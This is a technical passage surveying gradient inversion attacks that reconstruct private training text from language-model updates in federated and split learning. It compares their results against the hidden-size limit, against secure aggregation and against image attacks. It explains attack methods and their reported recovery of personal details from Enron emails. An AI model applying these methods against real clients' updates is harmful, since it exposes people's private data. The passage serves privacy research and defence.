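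Beam search commits to early words before it knows how the sentence will end, so FILM then tries to improve the result. For 200 steps it cuts the sentence into phrases and rearranges them. For another 200 it swaps, deletes or inserts single tokens. At each step it picks the version with the lowest score:

score = perplexity + β × size of the candidate's gradient

Perplexity is e raised to the model's average loss per token, so fluent text has a low perplexity. The second term is the size of the gradient that the candidate sentence would produce by itself, and β sets its weight (β = 1 worked best). Gupta and colleagues included it because sentences the model has trained on tend to have smaller gradients than slightly altered versions.

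Neither term compares the candidate with the gradient the observer intercepted. FILM gets the word list and maximum length from that gradient, but infers word order entirely from the model. This works best if the model has already trained on the text and memorized parts of it. For single Wikipedia sentences, the average ROUGE-L was 0.41 with the original pre-trained GPT-2 and 0.53 after further training on the Wikipedia data.

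The next table gives average scores over 20 batches for two datasets, Wikipedia and emails from the energy company Enron, after GPT-2 had trained on the respective dataset. Each cell lists ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L.

| Sentences in the batch | Wikipedia | Enron emails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 / 0.44 / 0.54 | 0.73 / 0.45 / 0.61 |
| 16 | 0.38 / 0.16 / 0.27 | 0.41 / 0.20 / 0.31 |
| 64 | 0.34 / 0.14 / 0.26 | 0.37 / 0.18 / 0.29 |
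| 128 | 0.37 / 0.14 / 0.29 | 0.37 / 0.19 / 0.29 |

Gupta and colleagues call the recovery of single sentences near-perfect, but that describes the best cases better than the average. The test conditions also favored the attack. The researchers kept only sentences with fewer than 40 tokens and a perplexity below 50 on the original GPT-2, which excluded the kind of text hardest for a fluency search. The search started from a perfect word list, which a real eavesdropper probably couldn't get from GPT-2's tied embedding table.

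### Recovered or guessed?

The scores barely change between batches of 16 and 128 sentences, although the larger batch gives the search many more words to choose from. Some of the remaining overlap is probably chance, because a fluent sentence made of common words will fairly often resemble one of 128 originals even if the attack has recovered nothing.

The published examples show that FILM's mistakes can be convincing, and nothing in the output marks which details are wrong. In the best Wikipedia result for a batch of 128, the original text said that a remastered game would come out on PlayStation 4, Xbox One and PC on November 4, 2016. FILM recovered all three platforms but added PlayStation 3, and it dated the PC release to November 18, 2014. In the best Enron result, it correctly recovered that the company had ousted its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, over partnerships he ran,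 but it put their cost at more than $1 billion instead of the $35 million given in the email.

The same email was also FILM's best result for batches of 16, where it got the amount right. This suggests the model had partly memorized the email, perhaps because the news appeared in several emails. In that case, much of the sentence came from the model rather than the intercepted gradient.

Running the search without the word list helps separate the gradient's contribution from the model's. With small batches, the search did clearly worse without the list. With larger batches, the list still helped it recover many more names. So the gradient does help, but in large batches it contributes mostly individual words, and the model supplies much of the sentence around them.

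Recovering more than one sentence makes the problem worse. FILM can repeat the search with a penalty for phrases it has already used. After 100 repetitions on a batch of 16 sentences, it had found about a third of them, counting any with a ROUGE-L above 0.25. But only 7% of the sentences it generated met that low standard, and Gupta and colleagues had no method for identifying them.

In *FedSpy-LLM*, Meerza, Wang and Liu (2026) point out that "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" are both fluent, so an attack can't use fluency to choose between them. Their attack therefore takes the order from the gradient. It first recovers the words by gradient matching. It then tries each word in the first position, computes the gradient that the partial sentence would produce, and keeps the word whose gradient is closest in direction to the observed one. It repeats this for each later position,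 using the words that remain. A sentence of 20 words takes about 210 gradient computations.

A correct beginning plausibly matches the full sentence's gradient better than a wrong one does, because the gradient of a next-word task is a sum over positions and the correct beginning contributes some of the terms. But the theorem that Meerza and colleagues offer in support doesn't establish this. It compares how well the correct beginning matches the full sentence with how well the wrong beginning matches the correct one, while the attack depends on which beginning matches the full sentence better. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) instead alternates between gradient matching to find the words and beam search to reorder them.

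The output layer offers more direct evidence of word order. When a model predicts text, its gradient row for a token contains the final vectors at the positions just before that token. In the medical example, the row for "diabetes" contains the vector that the model computed after "Anna has", and the row for "asthma" contains the one after "Ben has". Shrikanth and colleagues use this to guide their beam search:

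score of the next token = similarity(final vector of the partial sentence, −row of the next token) + λ × log probability of the next token

The minus sign is there because the correct token has a negative error signal. Every row also contains vectors from all the other positions, so the researchers first remove the directions the rows share. The similarity term alone sometimes gives a wrong continuation as high a score as the right one. The second term, with a small weight λ, breaks such ties in favor of the more fluent continuation.

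Most sentences this search produces are still wrong, so Shrikanth and colleagues compare each one's predicted gradient rows with the observed rows. They accept a sentence only if at least three different tokens fit at about the same scale and one of them is near the end (otherwise the beginning of a longer sentence could pass). In their experiments, every sentence that passed was an exact copy of one in the clients' data. Such a check lets an observer tell recovered text from fluent guesses, but it can't recover a sentence the search never proposed.

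## How many words one update can give away

Attacks that test whether vectors lie in a gradient's span can recover dozens of sentences word for word, but only while the update contains fewer tokens than the model's hidden size. Beyond that, every token in the vocabulary passes the test. Several attacks from 2026 try to get around this limit. Real federated systems also complicate these attacks, because the observer often sees several training steps or several clients' updates added together.

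### Where the span test stops working

An attention gradient spans at most d independent directions, and each different input vector normally adds one. While T is smaller than d, a wrong token fails the test because its vector lies partly outside that span. Once T reaches d, the span normally covers the whole space, so every token has a distance of zero and passes the test.

The test fails abruptly near T = d. By the formula √(1 − T/d), a random unit vector in GPT-2 (d = 768) is typically about 0.30 from the span when the update has 700 tokens, 0.10 when it has 760 and 0.04 when it has 767. Even 0.04 is thousands of times larger than the first-layer threshold of 10⁻⁵ in *DAGER*. With perfect arithmetic, the test would work for 767 tokens and fail completely for 768. Rounding errors make it fail at slightly fewer tokens, because they hide the weakest of the true directions.

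Repeated words delay the failure, mainly in the first layer. In a model with rotary positions, every occurrence of "the" has the same first-layer vector, so together they take up only one direction. In the second layer, the vector also depends on the preceding words, so nearly every occurrence takes up a separate direction. If an update is slightly over the limit, an attacker could still recover the list of words from the first layer but could no longer use the second layer to work out how they were arranged.

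*DAGER* tested the limit by attacking large batches on GPT-2 and on the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, which has a hidden size of 4,096. The table gives the ROUGE-1 scores.

| Dataset and model | 16 sentences | 32 sentences | 64 sentences | 128 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA, GPT-2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| CoLA, Llama 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SST-2, GPT-2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.14 |
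| SST-2, Llama 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, GPT-2 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, Llama 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The scores on GPT-2 track the amount of text rather than the number of sentences. A batch of 128 CoLA sentences has about 830 words and scores 0.30; 128 SST-2 sentences have about 1,090 words and score 0.14; 64 Rotten Tomatoes sentences have about 1,180 words and score 0.03; and 128 Rotten Tomatoes sentences have about 2,370 words and score 0.00. These word counts assume that each sentence's length is the midpoint of its dataset's typical range. All the other batches have fewer than 600 words by this estimate, and all scored at least 0.93. Token counts are somewhat higher because the tokenizer splits some words, but even the largest batch is well below Llama 2's limit of 4,096 tokens.

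The score of 0.30 on CoLA would have been zero without a workaround. The attack keeps at most the d − 20 strongest directions of the gradient (748 for GPT-2), so at least 20 are always discarded. True tokens presumably point less in the discarded directions than other tokens do, because the gradient is weakest there. Doubling the Rotten Tomatoes batch from 32 to 64 sentences took the score from 0.98 to 0.03, so *DAGER*'s conclusion that the attack loses effectiveness only gradually above the limit holds in a narrow band at best.

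### Why larger models leak more

A larger hidden size leaves more directions empty for the same text. Text recovered from an update on 64 Rotten Tomatoes sentences had a ROUGE-1 of 0.44 for GPT-2 Large, which has a hidden size of 1,280, and 0.03 for the smallest GPT-2. With 128 sentences, both scores were zero. A GPT-2 already fine-tuned on the dataset for two passes leaked about as much as the original, as did one trained on next-token prediction.

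For the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3, the limit is 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 English words. The attack remains practical on large models because it runs only the first block, but a batch of 128 sentences on Llama 2 still took more than two hours.

The text can also be a single long document. In one experiment, *DAGER* recovered 512 tokens of a European human-rights case from GPT-2's gradients without error, while LAMP, the earlier gradient-matching attack, reached a ROUGE-1 of 0.10.

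Pre-training batches typically contain millions of tokens, far more than any model's hidden size d. The span test therefore mainly threatens fine-tuning, where a client may train on a few messages or medical notes at a time. If the client trains only a small adapter, the adapter's rank sets a tighter limit than d.

### The embedding rows have no such limit

In a model with separate input and output tables, the word list from the embedding rows stays exact as the update grows, but it becomes less informative. Shrikanth and colleagues tested updates with up to 65,536 tokens. At that size, a token that makes up one in 100,000 of ordinary text has a 48% chance of appearing, compared with 2% in an update of 2,048 tokens. A token that makes up one in ten million still has less than a 1% chance, so its presence in the list remains informative.

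### Choosing sentences by their whole gradient

The limit of d tokens comes from the span test. The gradient can hold much more text, so an attack that uses more of its entries could in principle recover more.

SOMP, the attack by Li and Li, does this by comparing complete gradients. It first ranks the vocabulary using the separate attention heads and keeps 960 to 3,200 tokens, depending on the batch size. A beam search then combines these tokens into candidate sentences. It favors fluent sentences whose vectors fit the second layer's gradient, again head by head, and penalizes repetition so that the candidates differ.

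Finally, the attack computes the gradient g_i that each candidate would produce by itself, and looks for a few candidates whose gradients add up to the observed one:

observed gradient ≈ α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + …, with at most B of the weights α different from zero

This is a sparse recovery problem, because only a few of the many candidate sentences belong in the sum. SOMP solves it with orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard procedure. It picks the candidate whose gradient is closest in direction to the observed gradient, subtracts that candidate's contribution, and picks the best match for what is left. After each pick, it recalculates the weights of all the sentences chosen so far. It stops after B sentences or when almost nothing remains.

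In GPT-J, a decoder with 6 billion weights and a hidden size of 4,096, the first query gradient has about 17 million entries. In a space that large, the gradients of 16 or even 128 different texts are almost always independent, however many tokens the texts contain. The final step therefore doesn't fail when T reaches d. But it can only select from sentences the search has produced, and the search still relies on directions in the attention gradients.

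Li and Li tested SOMP on IMDB movie reviews cut off at 512 tokens, and ran their own version of the DAGER attack for comparison. Each cell shows the ROUGE-1 score on GPT-J, then the ROUGE-2 score.

| Attack | 4 reviews | 8 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| SOMP | 0.94 / 0.89 | 0.88 / 0.74 |
| DAGER | 0.89 / 0.58 | 0.69 / 0.39 |

For batches of 16 reviews, the paper reports scores of 0.76 for SOMP and 0.32 for DAGER. It labels these scores ROUGE-L, but the label may be wrong, because its scores for smaller IMDB batches under that label match the ROUGE-2 scores in its appendix exactly. On Qwen3, a newer decoder with 8 billion weights, scores for batches of 16 reviews ranged from 0.73 in French to 0.84 in English and Chinese. Scores were lowest in French and Italian, probably because the tokenizer splits their words into more pieces. Li and Li also report that SOMP recovers meaningful text from batches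 of 128.

These results clearly favor SOMP for batches of long texts, and removing the final selection step lowered its scores more than any other change. It is less clear how far the updates exceeded the limit, because 512 tokens is only the maximum review length. Sixteen reviews of that length would have 8,192 tokens, twice GPT-J's hidden size. On GPT-2, the version of DAGER used for comparison reached a ROUGE-1 of 0.68 with eight reviews. If these reviews averaged more than 96 tokens each, the batch was over GPT-2's limit, where DAGER's scores in its original experiments soon dropped to almost zero. Either the reviews were unusually short or the two versions of the attack behave differently.

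### Adding the span to gradient matching

FedSpy-LLM, the attack by Meerza and colleagues, adds to its gradient matching a penalty for dummy vectors that leave the span:

loss = mismatch between the gradients + γ × distance of the dummy vectors from the span

The weight γ controls how strongly the span guides the search. The attack also keeps every entry of a dummy vector within the range of the embedding table, because the vectors otherwise tend to grow without limit. Once T reaches d, the distance to the span is zero for every vector, so the attack can continue but only with gradient matching.

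Meerza and colleagues compared it with their own run of DAGER on Rotten Tomatoes. The table gives ROUGE-1.

| Model and attack | 16 sentences | 32 sentences | 64 sentences | 128 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, FedSpy-LLM | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| GPT-2, DAGER | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| BERT, FedSpy-LLM | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| BERT, DAGER | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

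FedSpy-LLM's clearest gain over DAGER is on BERT, where DAGER has to search through combinations of words. On GPT-2, FedSpy-LLM does better only above the limit, and its scores there are low. Much of a ROUGE-1 of 0.28 may come from common words that any two movie reviews share. On the shorter CoLA sentences, DAGER still scored much higher at a batch size of 64, with 0.86 against FedSpy-LLM's 0.48. With GPT-2 and clinical notes, FedSpy-LLM's ROUGE-1 fell from 0.77 for 16 notes to 0.20 for 128.

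There are two reasons to treat the comparison with caution. First, DAGER scored 0.75 here for 32 Rotten Tomatoes sentences, but 0.98 in its original paper. Second, some of the ROUGE-L scores can't be right. For 16 CoLA sentences on GPT-2, Meerza and colleagues give DAGER perfect ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 scores but a ROUGE-L of only 0.64, although short sentences that share every pair of adjacent words are almost always identical.

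### Combining constraints from several layers

An attack can also use the gradients of many layers at once, as Bouros and Liavas do for images. Their attack adjusts a dummy image by gradient matching and adds a penalty when the input to any fully connected layer falls outside the space that the layer's gradient allows. This space can be the ordinary span or the narrower set that the attack finds by dividing by the bias gradient.

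For a language model, considering only combinations whose coefficients add up to one would raise the limit by exactly one token. These combinations of T vectors form a flat surface with T − 1 dimensions, so they fill the d-dimensional space at d + 1 tokens instead of d.

Using more layers doesn't raise the limit much either, because most layers of a transformer take inputs with d numbers. The second feed-forward layer takes wider inputs, often with 4d numbers, but it has d outputs, so its gradient has only d columns and can't span more than d input vectors. TIGER, the closest counterpart for text, combines 15 layers of an encoder, but the largest updates in its results above had only 256 tokens. Combining layers makes the search easier and more robust, but it doesn't let the span hold more text.

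### Subtracting the sentences already found

The strongest evidence of exact recovery above the limit comes from the attack by Shrikanth and colleagues, in which one client reconstructs other clients' sentences. Its beam search and its check of each candidate's gradient rows appeared in earlier chapters. What gets it past the limit is a step called peeling:

remaining gradient = observed gradient − sum of (β × gradient of the sentence) over all sentences found so far

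Here β is the scale at which a sentence's gradient appears in the update, which the attack estimates when it checks the sentence. The attack subtracts the gradients of the sentences it has found, searches what remains, and repeats this until a search finds nothing new. In a test with 128 movie-review sentences on Pythia-160M (d = 768), the first search found 51 sentences, and seven more rounds found another 49.

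This update had at most 2,048 tokens, since each sentence had up to 16. It was over the limit because it had 921 different tokens. At the same setting, the attack recovered 123 of 128 sentences from Enron emails and 117 of 128 from medical papers. Shrikanth and colleagues report exact recovery of at most 80.2% of sentences for updates with up to four times as many tokens as the hidden size, which is lower than both of those results.

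The attack also has a higher limit than the span test. It uses the gradient of the first block's feed-forward layer to estimate one total error signal for each different token. With q different tokens, there are d × q unknown numbers. The gradient provides d × m equations, where m is the width of the feed-forward layer, so the answer can be unique only if q is at most m. In Pythia-160M, m is 3,072, four times the hidden size. A repeated token counts only once towards q, so the total number of tokens can be larger.

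This higher limit doesn't guarantee that the attack recovers the sentences. Each error signal combines all the contexts in which a word occurred, so the contexts of common words become harder to separate as the update grows. Peeling helps only if the first search finds something to subtract. Recovery fell to 41–43% with 512 sentences of up to 8 tokens and approached zero with much larger updates.

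The attack's check is also less reliable for long sentences. The attack recovered all 32 Enron texts in full when they were cut off at 16 to 48 tokens. At 64 tokens, only 80% of the sentences that passed the check were exact copies, and at 96 tokens, 67% were. With the reduced version of the attack on GPT-2, 38 of the 57 sentences that passed were exact copies.

Shrikanth and colleagues report that DAGER, FILM and SOMP recovered no sentence exactly in any of their tests, even below the limit. DAGER's result partly reflects the scoring, because a sentence recovered in full except for the missing last token doesn't count as exact. For SOMP, the researchers wrote their own version because no public code was available.

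The attack recovered private information from one update that combined 128 Enron sentences. The recovered text contained a full name with a street address, several phone numbers, a note about a doctor's appointment and a remark about a budget that included salaries.

### Several local steps

The span test still works after several local steps if the input vectors stay the same. With the step size η and the error signals D₁, D₂ and so on, the total change in a weight matrix is

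−η(ZᵀD₁ + ZᵀD₂ + …) = −ηZᵀ(D₁ + D₂ + …)

Splitting the data into mini-batches doesn't change this form, because a sentence missing from a step has error signals of zero there. T therefore counts all the text the client used during the round, but training on the same text again doesn't increase T.

*DAGER* tested this with 16 Rotten Tomatoes sentences on GPT-2. The number of passes and the mini-batch size determine the number of steps in the table.

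| Passes | Mini-batch | Step size | Steps | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.0001 | 8 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.0001 | 20 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.0001 | 40 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.0001 | 80 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.0001 | 80 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.0001 | 20 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 16 | 0.0001 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.00005 | 40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
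| 10 | 4 | 0.0005 | 40 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

The step size mattered more than the number of steps, because larger steps shift the second layer's input vectors further. Li and Li tested SOMP under nearly the same settings and got similar scores, including a ROUGE-1 of 0.95 for ten passes in mini-batches of four.

Both sets of experiments used only 16 sentences, well within GPT-2's limit. A client that trains on hundreds of sentences in a round would exceed that limit, even with small mini-batches.

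The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas developers usually fine-tune language models with Adam or a similar optimizer. Adam rescales each entry of the gradient separately, so the resulting update generally has full rank even if the gradient has only a few independent directions. The span test in its present form would therefore probably fail against a client that trains with Adam. Neither paper's experiments with local steps cover Adam.

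### Secure aggregation

With secure aggregation, T counts the tokens of all clients together. If 50 phones each train on 100 tokens, the sum covers 5,000 tokens, which is too many for the span test on the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2. Five hospitals with 400 tokens each would be within that model's limit. On GPT-2, 50 clients could contribute only 15 tokens each. Larger rounds, which can include thousands of phones, are far beyond either model's limit.

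Meerza and colleagues explicitly exclude secure aggregation and assume that the attacker sees each client's gradient separately. Li and Li use "aggregated gradient" to mean the average over one client's batch, and their experiments don't include a sum over clients.

The attack by Shrikanth and colleagues is the most relevant here, because a participant normally sees only the combined update anyway. With c clients in the round, including the attacker, the attacker recovers the others' average as

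average of the others = (c × combined gradient − own gradient) / (c − 1)

A server behind secure aggregation receives much the same information, but it has no share of its own to subtract. The researchers tested the attack on 512 sentences divided in two ways. It recovered 43.2% of them when many clients had 8 sentences each, and 40.8% when four clients had 128 each. Adding clients protected the text only by increasing the total number of sentences.

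Secure aggregation can't hide who wrote a text that identifies its writer, such as an email signed with a name and phone number, no matter how many clients take part.

### The dispute over realism

Researchers disagree about whether laboratory attacks carry over to deployed systems. The 2025 USENIX Security review *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning* concludes that gradient inversion is limited in practice because realistic local training weakens it, its success depends heavily on the model, and simple processing of the gradients can block it. In *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*, Fan and colleagues (2025) attribute earlier failures to poor gradient matching and report that an improved attack still reconstructs data under conditions modeled on industry practice. Their work mainly concerns images, so it doesn't settle the question for text.

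For language models, the objection about local training is only partly convincing. DAGER still worked after 80 local steps, but that test used a small amount of text and plain gradient descent. The objection that success depends on the model has more support, because there is a gap between GPT-2 and BERT, and Shrikanth and colleagues had difficulty outside one family of designs.

More fundamentally, the observer may not be able to obtain the right gradient, since most of the attacks start from the exact gradient of one client's batch. A server has that gradient if it collects separate updates after a single step, but not if it receives the result of many Adam steps or only a sum over hundreds of phones. The attacks are therefore most realistic when a few organizations fine-tune a large decoder on small batches without secure aggregation. For large groups of phones, the more plausible leak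 is a list of rare words.

### Split models

In split learning, the limit of d tokens doesn't apply because the observer sees a separate signal for each token, whereas a weight gradient adds the tokens' contributions together. The client runs the model's first layers and sends the server the resulting vector for each token. The server runs the remaining layers and sends back the error signal for each vector.

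In *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models*, Politis and Pappas (2026) measured how much the returned error signals help an attacker who already sees the vectors. They split GPT-2 after the sixth of its twelve layers and attacked 256 Wikipedia passages of 32 tokens each. The attacker had the public GPT-2 weights and 32 public passages, but not the client's trained weights.

For each position, the attacker used the observed vector to list 32 likely tokens. A second version of the attack replaced half of this list with tokens inferred from the error signals, which carry information about the next word because the model was trained to predict it. Both versions then built the text from left to right, keeping the candidates whose recalculated vectors best matched the observed ones.

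| What the attacker sees | Tokens recovered | Passages recovered without an error |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors only | 94.20% | 13.71% |
| Vectors and error signals | 97.38% | 37.77% |

The error signals raised token recovery by only about three percentage points but nearly tripled the number of perfect passages. Most of that increase comes from compounding over 32 tokens. If each token had an independent 94.20% chance of being right, all 32 would be right 15% of the time. At 97.38%, they would all be right 43% of the time. When the researchers gave the attacker the error signals from a different passage, token recovery fell to 93.91%, so the gain came from information about the text.

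The first token was wrong in nearly half of the reconstructions, with or without the error signals, because no earlier position predicts it. In about a third of these cases, the mistake was only a missing or extra space before the word. When the attacker had the client's trained weights instead of the public ones, the error signals raised the share of perfect passages from 20% to 59%.

Attacks on weight gradients can instead concentrate their mistakes in a few badly damaged sentences and recover most of the others in full. In DAGER's tests with ten local passes in mini-batches of four, ROUGE-1 (single words) and ROUGE-2 (neighboring pairs) were both about 0.95. Independent errors at 95% token accuracy would have left only about 90% of neighboring pairs intact, so the mistakes must have been concentrated in this way.

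## Why text is often more exposed than images

For several years, researchers regarded text as safer training data than images. According to *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training*, many thought that, because tokens are discrete, attacks on language models were less effective than attacks on image models or worked only in unrealistic settings. This view fitted the attacks of the time, which relied on gradient matching. They reconstructed data through many small adjustments, such as making a pixel slightly brighter, which is harder with text because a word like "diabetes" has no slightly different version.

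An observer who can test every token in the vocabulary doesn't need to adjust a guess gradually. Short texts in a decoder now leak more completely than photographs do in most image models. But this difference depends on the models as well as the data, and some image models also leak their inputs exactly.

### Gradient matching on images

Zhu and colleagues begin with random noise as the dummy image and a random label. They compute the gradient that this pair would produce and compare it with the observed gradient:

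mismatch = sum over all weights of (dummy gradient − observed gradient)²

They then work out how the mismatch changes with each pixel, adjust every pixel's value slightly to reduce the mismatch, and repeat. Their image attacks ran for 1,200 rounds. The true image and label have a mismatch of zero.

Images suit this method because a nearly correct guess gives a nearly correct gradient. Suppose a layer has one weight, its input is a pixel with brightness 0.8, and the error signal is 3, so the observed gradient is 2.4. If the error signal stays the same, a dummy pixel of 0.5 gives a gradient of 1.5, and its squared difference from the observed gradient is 0.81. At 0.7, the gradient is 2.1 and the squared difference is 0.09. The search can approach the true brightness by reducing this difference, and if it stops at a brightness of 0.77, hardly anyone would notice the error in the picture.

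The attack differentiates the gradient itself, so it works best on smooth models. For their image tests, Zhu and colleagues used a convolutional network, the standard design for images before transformers. They replaced its ReLU, a common function that sets negative numbers to zero, with the smoother sigmoid.

Results in *SPEAR* (2024) suggest that the choice of activation function matters a great deal. The paper presents a different attack on images and also tests an earlier one, CI-Net, on photographs, measuring the results by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). On this logarithmic scale, 20 decibels means a typical pixel error of 10% of the brightness range, and 40 decibels means 1%. CI-Net reached 38.0 decibels on a sigmoid network but only 15.6, an error of about 17%, on the same network with ReLU.

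Larger images are much harder to reconstruct from gradients. In *MMGIA* (2025), Zheng, Cao and colleagues ran the attack by Zhu and colleagues on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with one image per gradient. They scored the reconstructions by SSIM (structural similarity), which is 1 for identical images and near 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.85 for 32-by-32-pixel images from the CIFAR-100 dataset and 0.28 for photographs from Flickr. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, while one of 224 by 224 has 150,528.

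Batches are harder still because N images can be reordered without changing their gradient, which gives N! equally good solutions. Zhu and colleagues found that the search converged too slowly when it adjusted all the images together, but worked when it adjusted one image at a time.

Bouros and Liavas describe several kinds of later attacks that add general knowledge about images. One penalizes large differences between neighboring pixels, because natural images are mostly smooth. Another compares the dummy images with statistics that some networks store about their training data. A third searches only among pictures that an image generator can produce, but this requires a generator trained on similar pictures, which may not be available.

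### Gradient matching on text

Zhu and colleagues also attacked BERT. They adjusted the input vectors instead of the words, and at the end replaced each vector with the token whose embedding was closest. On three sentences from a conference website, this recovered nearly all of the text within 30 rounds.

The replacement step can turn a small error into a wrong word. If "cat" had the value 0.8 and "dog" the value 0.75, a search for "cat" that stopped at 0.77 would return "dog". Real token vectors have hundreds of entries and usually lie much farther apart, so the step can return the right word even when the error is fairly large.

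Getting near the right vectors is harder. Suppose the attack has found "the man bit the dog" but the true sentence is "the dog bit the man". Correcting this in small steps means moving the vector for "man" towards "dog" and the vector for "dog" towards "man". Halfway, both positions hold the same average, which doesn't correspond to any word. If the mismatch is higher there than at the start, the search gets stuck on the wrong sentence.

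Two later attacks tried to improve the search. TAG (2021) adds the absolute differences between the gradients to the squared differences. LAMP (Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2022) adds a language model to steer the search towards natural text. It alternates between adjusting the vectors slightly and moving whole tokens, so it can swap "man" and "dog" without passing through the vectors halfway between them.

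*DAGER* tests both attacks, with 2,500 rounds each, on the base versions of GPT-2 and BERT. Each cell shows ROUGE-1, then ROUGE-2.

| Model and dataset | TAG, 1 sentence | LAMP, 1 sentence | TAG, 8 sentences | LAMP, 8 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, CoLA | 0.07 / 0.01 | 0.73 / 0.43 | 0.05 / 0.00 | 0.09 / 0.02 |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | 0.05 / 0.00 | 0.62 / 0.32 | 0.04 / 0.00 | 0.08 / 0.01 |
| GPT-2, Rotten Tomatoes | 0.07 / 0.00 | 0.31 / 0.09 | 0.06 / 0.00 | 0.07 / 0.00 |
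| BERT, CoLA | 0.79 / 0.10 | 0.90 / 0.52 | 0.46 / 0.04 | 0.53 / 0.13 |
| BERT, SST-2 | 0.75 / 0.19 | 0.89 / 0.57 | 0.50 / 0.09 | 0.57 / 0.19 |
| BERT, Rotten Tomatoes | 0.60 / 0.03 | 0.65 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.01 | 0.27 / 0.02 |

Text looked safe because, with batches of eight sentences, both attacks recovered almost nothing from GPT-2 and only some words, with little of their order, from BERT. LAMP was also slow, taking about 50 hours to attack 100 batches of eight Rotten Tomatoes sentences on GPT-2, compared with 3.5 hours for DAGER.

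Discrete tokens can't fully explain the low scores, because GPT-2 and BERT both use them, yet TAG scored 0.07 on GPT-2 and 0.79 on BERT for a single CoLA sentence. Attacks that test tokens directly do better on GPT-2 than on BERT, because GPT-2 has a causal mask. Whether text looks safe therefore depends on the attack as well as the model.

### Testing instead of adjusting

GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so an observer can test all of them at every position. The closest thing to a token in an image is a patch, a small square that a vision transformer processes as one unit. A color patch of 16 by 16 pixels has 768 values, and if each can take 256 levels, there are about 10¹⁸⁵⁰ possible patches.

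Digital images are technically discrete too, since their pixel values are whole numbers, but the list of tokens is short enough for an observer to go through. *SPEAR++* (2025), a follow-up to *SPEAR*, similarly says that filtering candidates from a finite set works only for discrete kinds of data.

The vocabulary also comes with the model and contains every token the model can receive. An image generator helps the observer less. It can rule out random noise, but it can't identify which of many realistic faces was in the batch, and it may be unable to produce the right one.

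Text also contains much less information than an image. Sixteen tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary carry at most 16 × log₂ 50,257, or about 250 bits, which fit easily into the gradient of a single weight matrix. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels takes up 1.2 million bits uncompressed. Even if compression removed 95% of that, about 60,000 bits would remain, 240 times as many as in the text.

This comparison has limits, because the gradient of a large image model also contains enough numbers to encode a whole picture. ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, or more than 150 for each of the 150,528 values in a 224×224 color image. The observer's main difficulty is separating the contributions that the gradient adds together.

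The embedding table's gradient helps reveal which tokens were in the input, because each token has its own row. A vision transformer instead multiplies every patch by the same matrix, so all the patches contribute to the same entries of that matrix's gradient, and no entry corresponds to a particular kind of patch.

### Why convolutions hide so much

A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image and applies the same weights at every position. A typical first layer takes in 3 by 3 pixels in three colors and produces 64 outputs at each position, so it has 3 × 3 × 3 × 64 = 1,728 weights. It can apply these weights at 50,176 positions on an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

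The outer-product rule applies here as well, because at each position the convolution is a linear layer with 27 inputs and 64 outputs:

G = ZᵀD, where Z is 50,176 by 27 and D is 50,176 by 64

In the span test's terms, this layer has a hidden size of 27 and receives 50,176 "tokens". Its gradient can have at most 27 independent directions, and even a small part of one image normally produces all 27, so every possible 3 by 3 square would pass the test. The gradient also provides only 1,728 equations for the image's 150,528 unknown values, or about one for every 87.

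Direct recovery works on fully connected layers, in which every input has its own weight to every output. Zhu and colleagues gave the same reason, in general terms, why it doesn't carry over to convolutional layers, where the features far outnumber the weights.

Deeper layers have many more weights, and gradient matching recovered small images from convolutional networks by using all of them together. But the observer has to solve for the whole image at once, while an observer of text can start by identifying one token.

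### Attention without a vocabulary

Vision transformers help separate the effect of the vocabulary from that of the architecture, because they use the same kind of attention layer as language models but take image patches as input.

ViT-Base has almost the same shape as BERT-Base. Both are encoders with a hidden size of 768, twelve blocks and twelve heads, and both learn their position vectors. ViT-Base splits a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches and adds one token for classification. The total of 197 tokens is well below the limit of 768, so the span test should work on one photograph if it needed only attention.

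By the outer-product rule, the first attention layer's gradient reveals a span of up to 197 directions that contains the input vector of every patch. For text, such a span is nearly always enough to identify the tokens, because almost none of the tokens absent from the text lie in it. For an image, the span reduces the unknown part of each patch from 768 numbers to 197, apart from the effects of normalization, but infinitely many possible patches still fit. Four photographs have 784 patches, which would normally fill the whole 768-dimensional space, so the span would reveal nothing.

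The published attacks are consistent with this. DAGER recovered single sentences from BERT's gradients without error. Lu and colleagues attacked vision transformers by gradient matching, with one image per gradient. They used a model with the dimensions of ViT-Base for ImageNet photographs and a smaller version for the smaller images. The table shows the average SSIM over 500 images from each dataset.

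| Attack | MNIST (handwritten digits) | CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures) | ImageNet (photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 0.997 | 0.959 | 0.056 |
| TAG | 0.998 | 0.965 | 0.062 |
| APRIL, by gradient matching | 0.998 | 0.991 | 0.099 |

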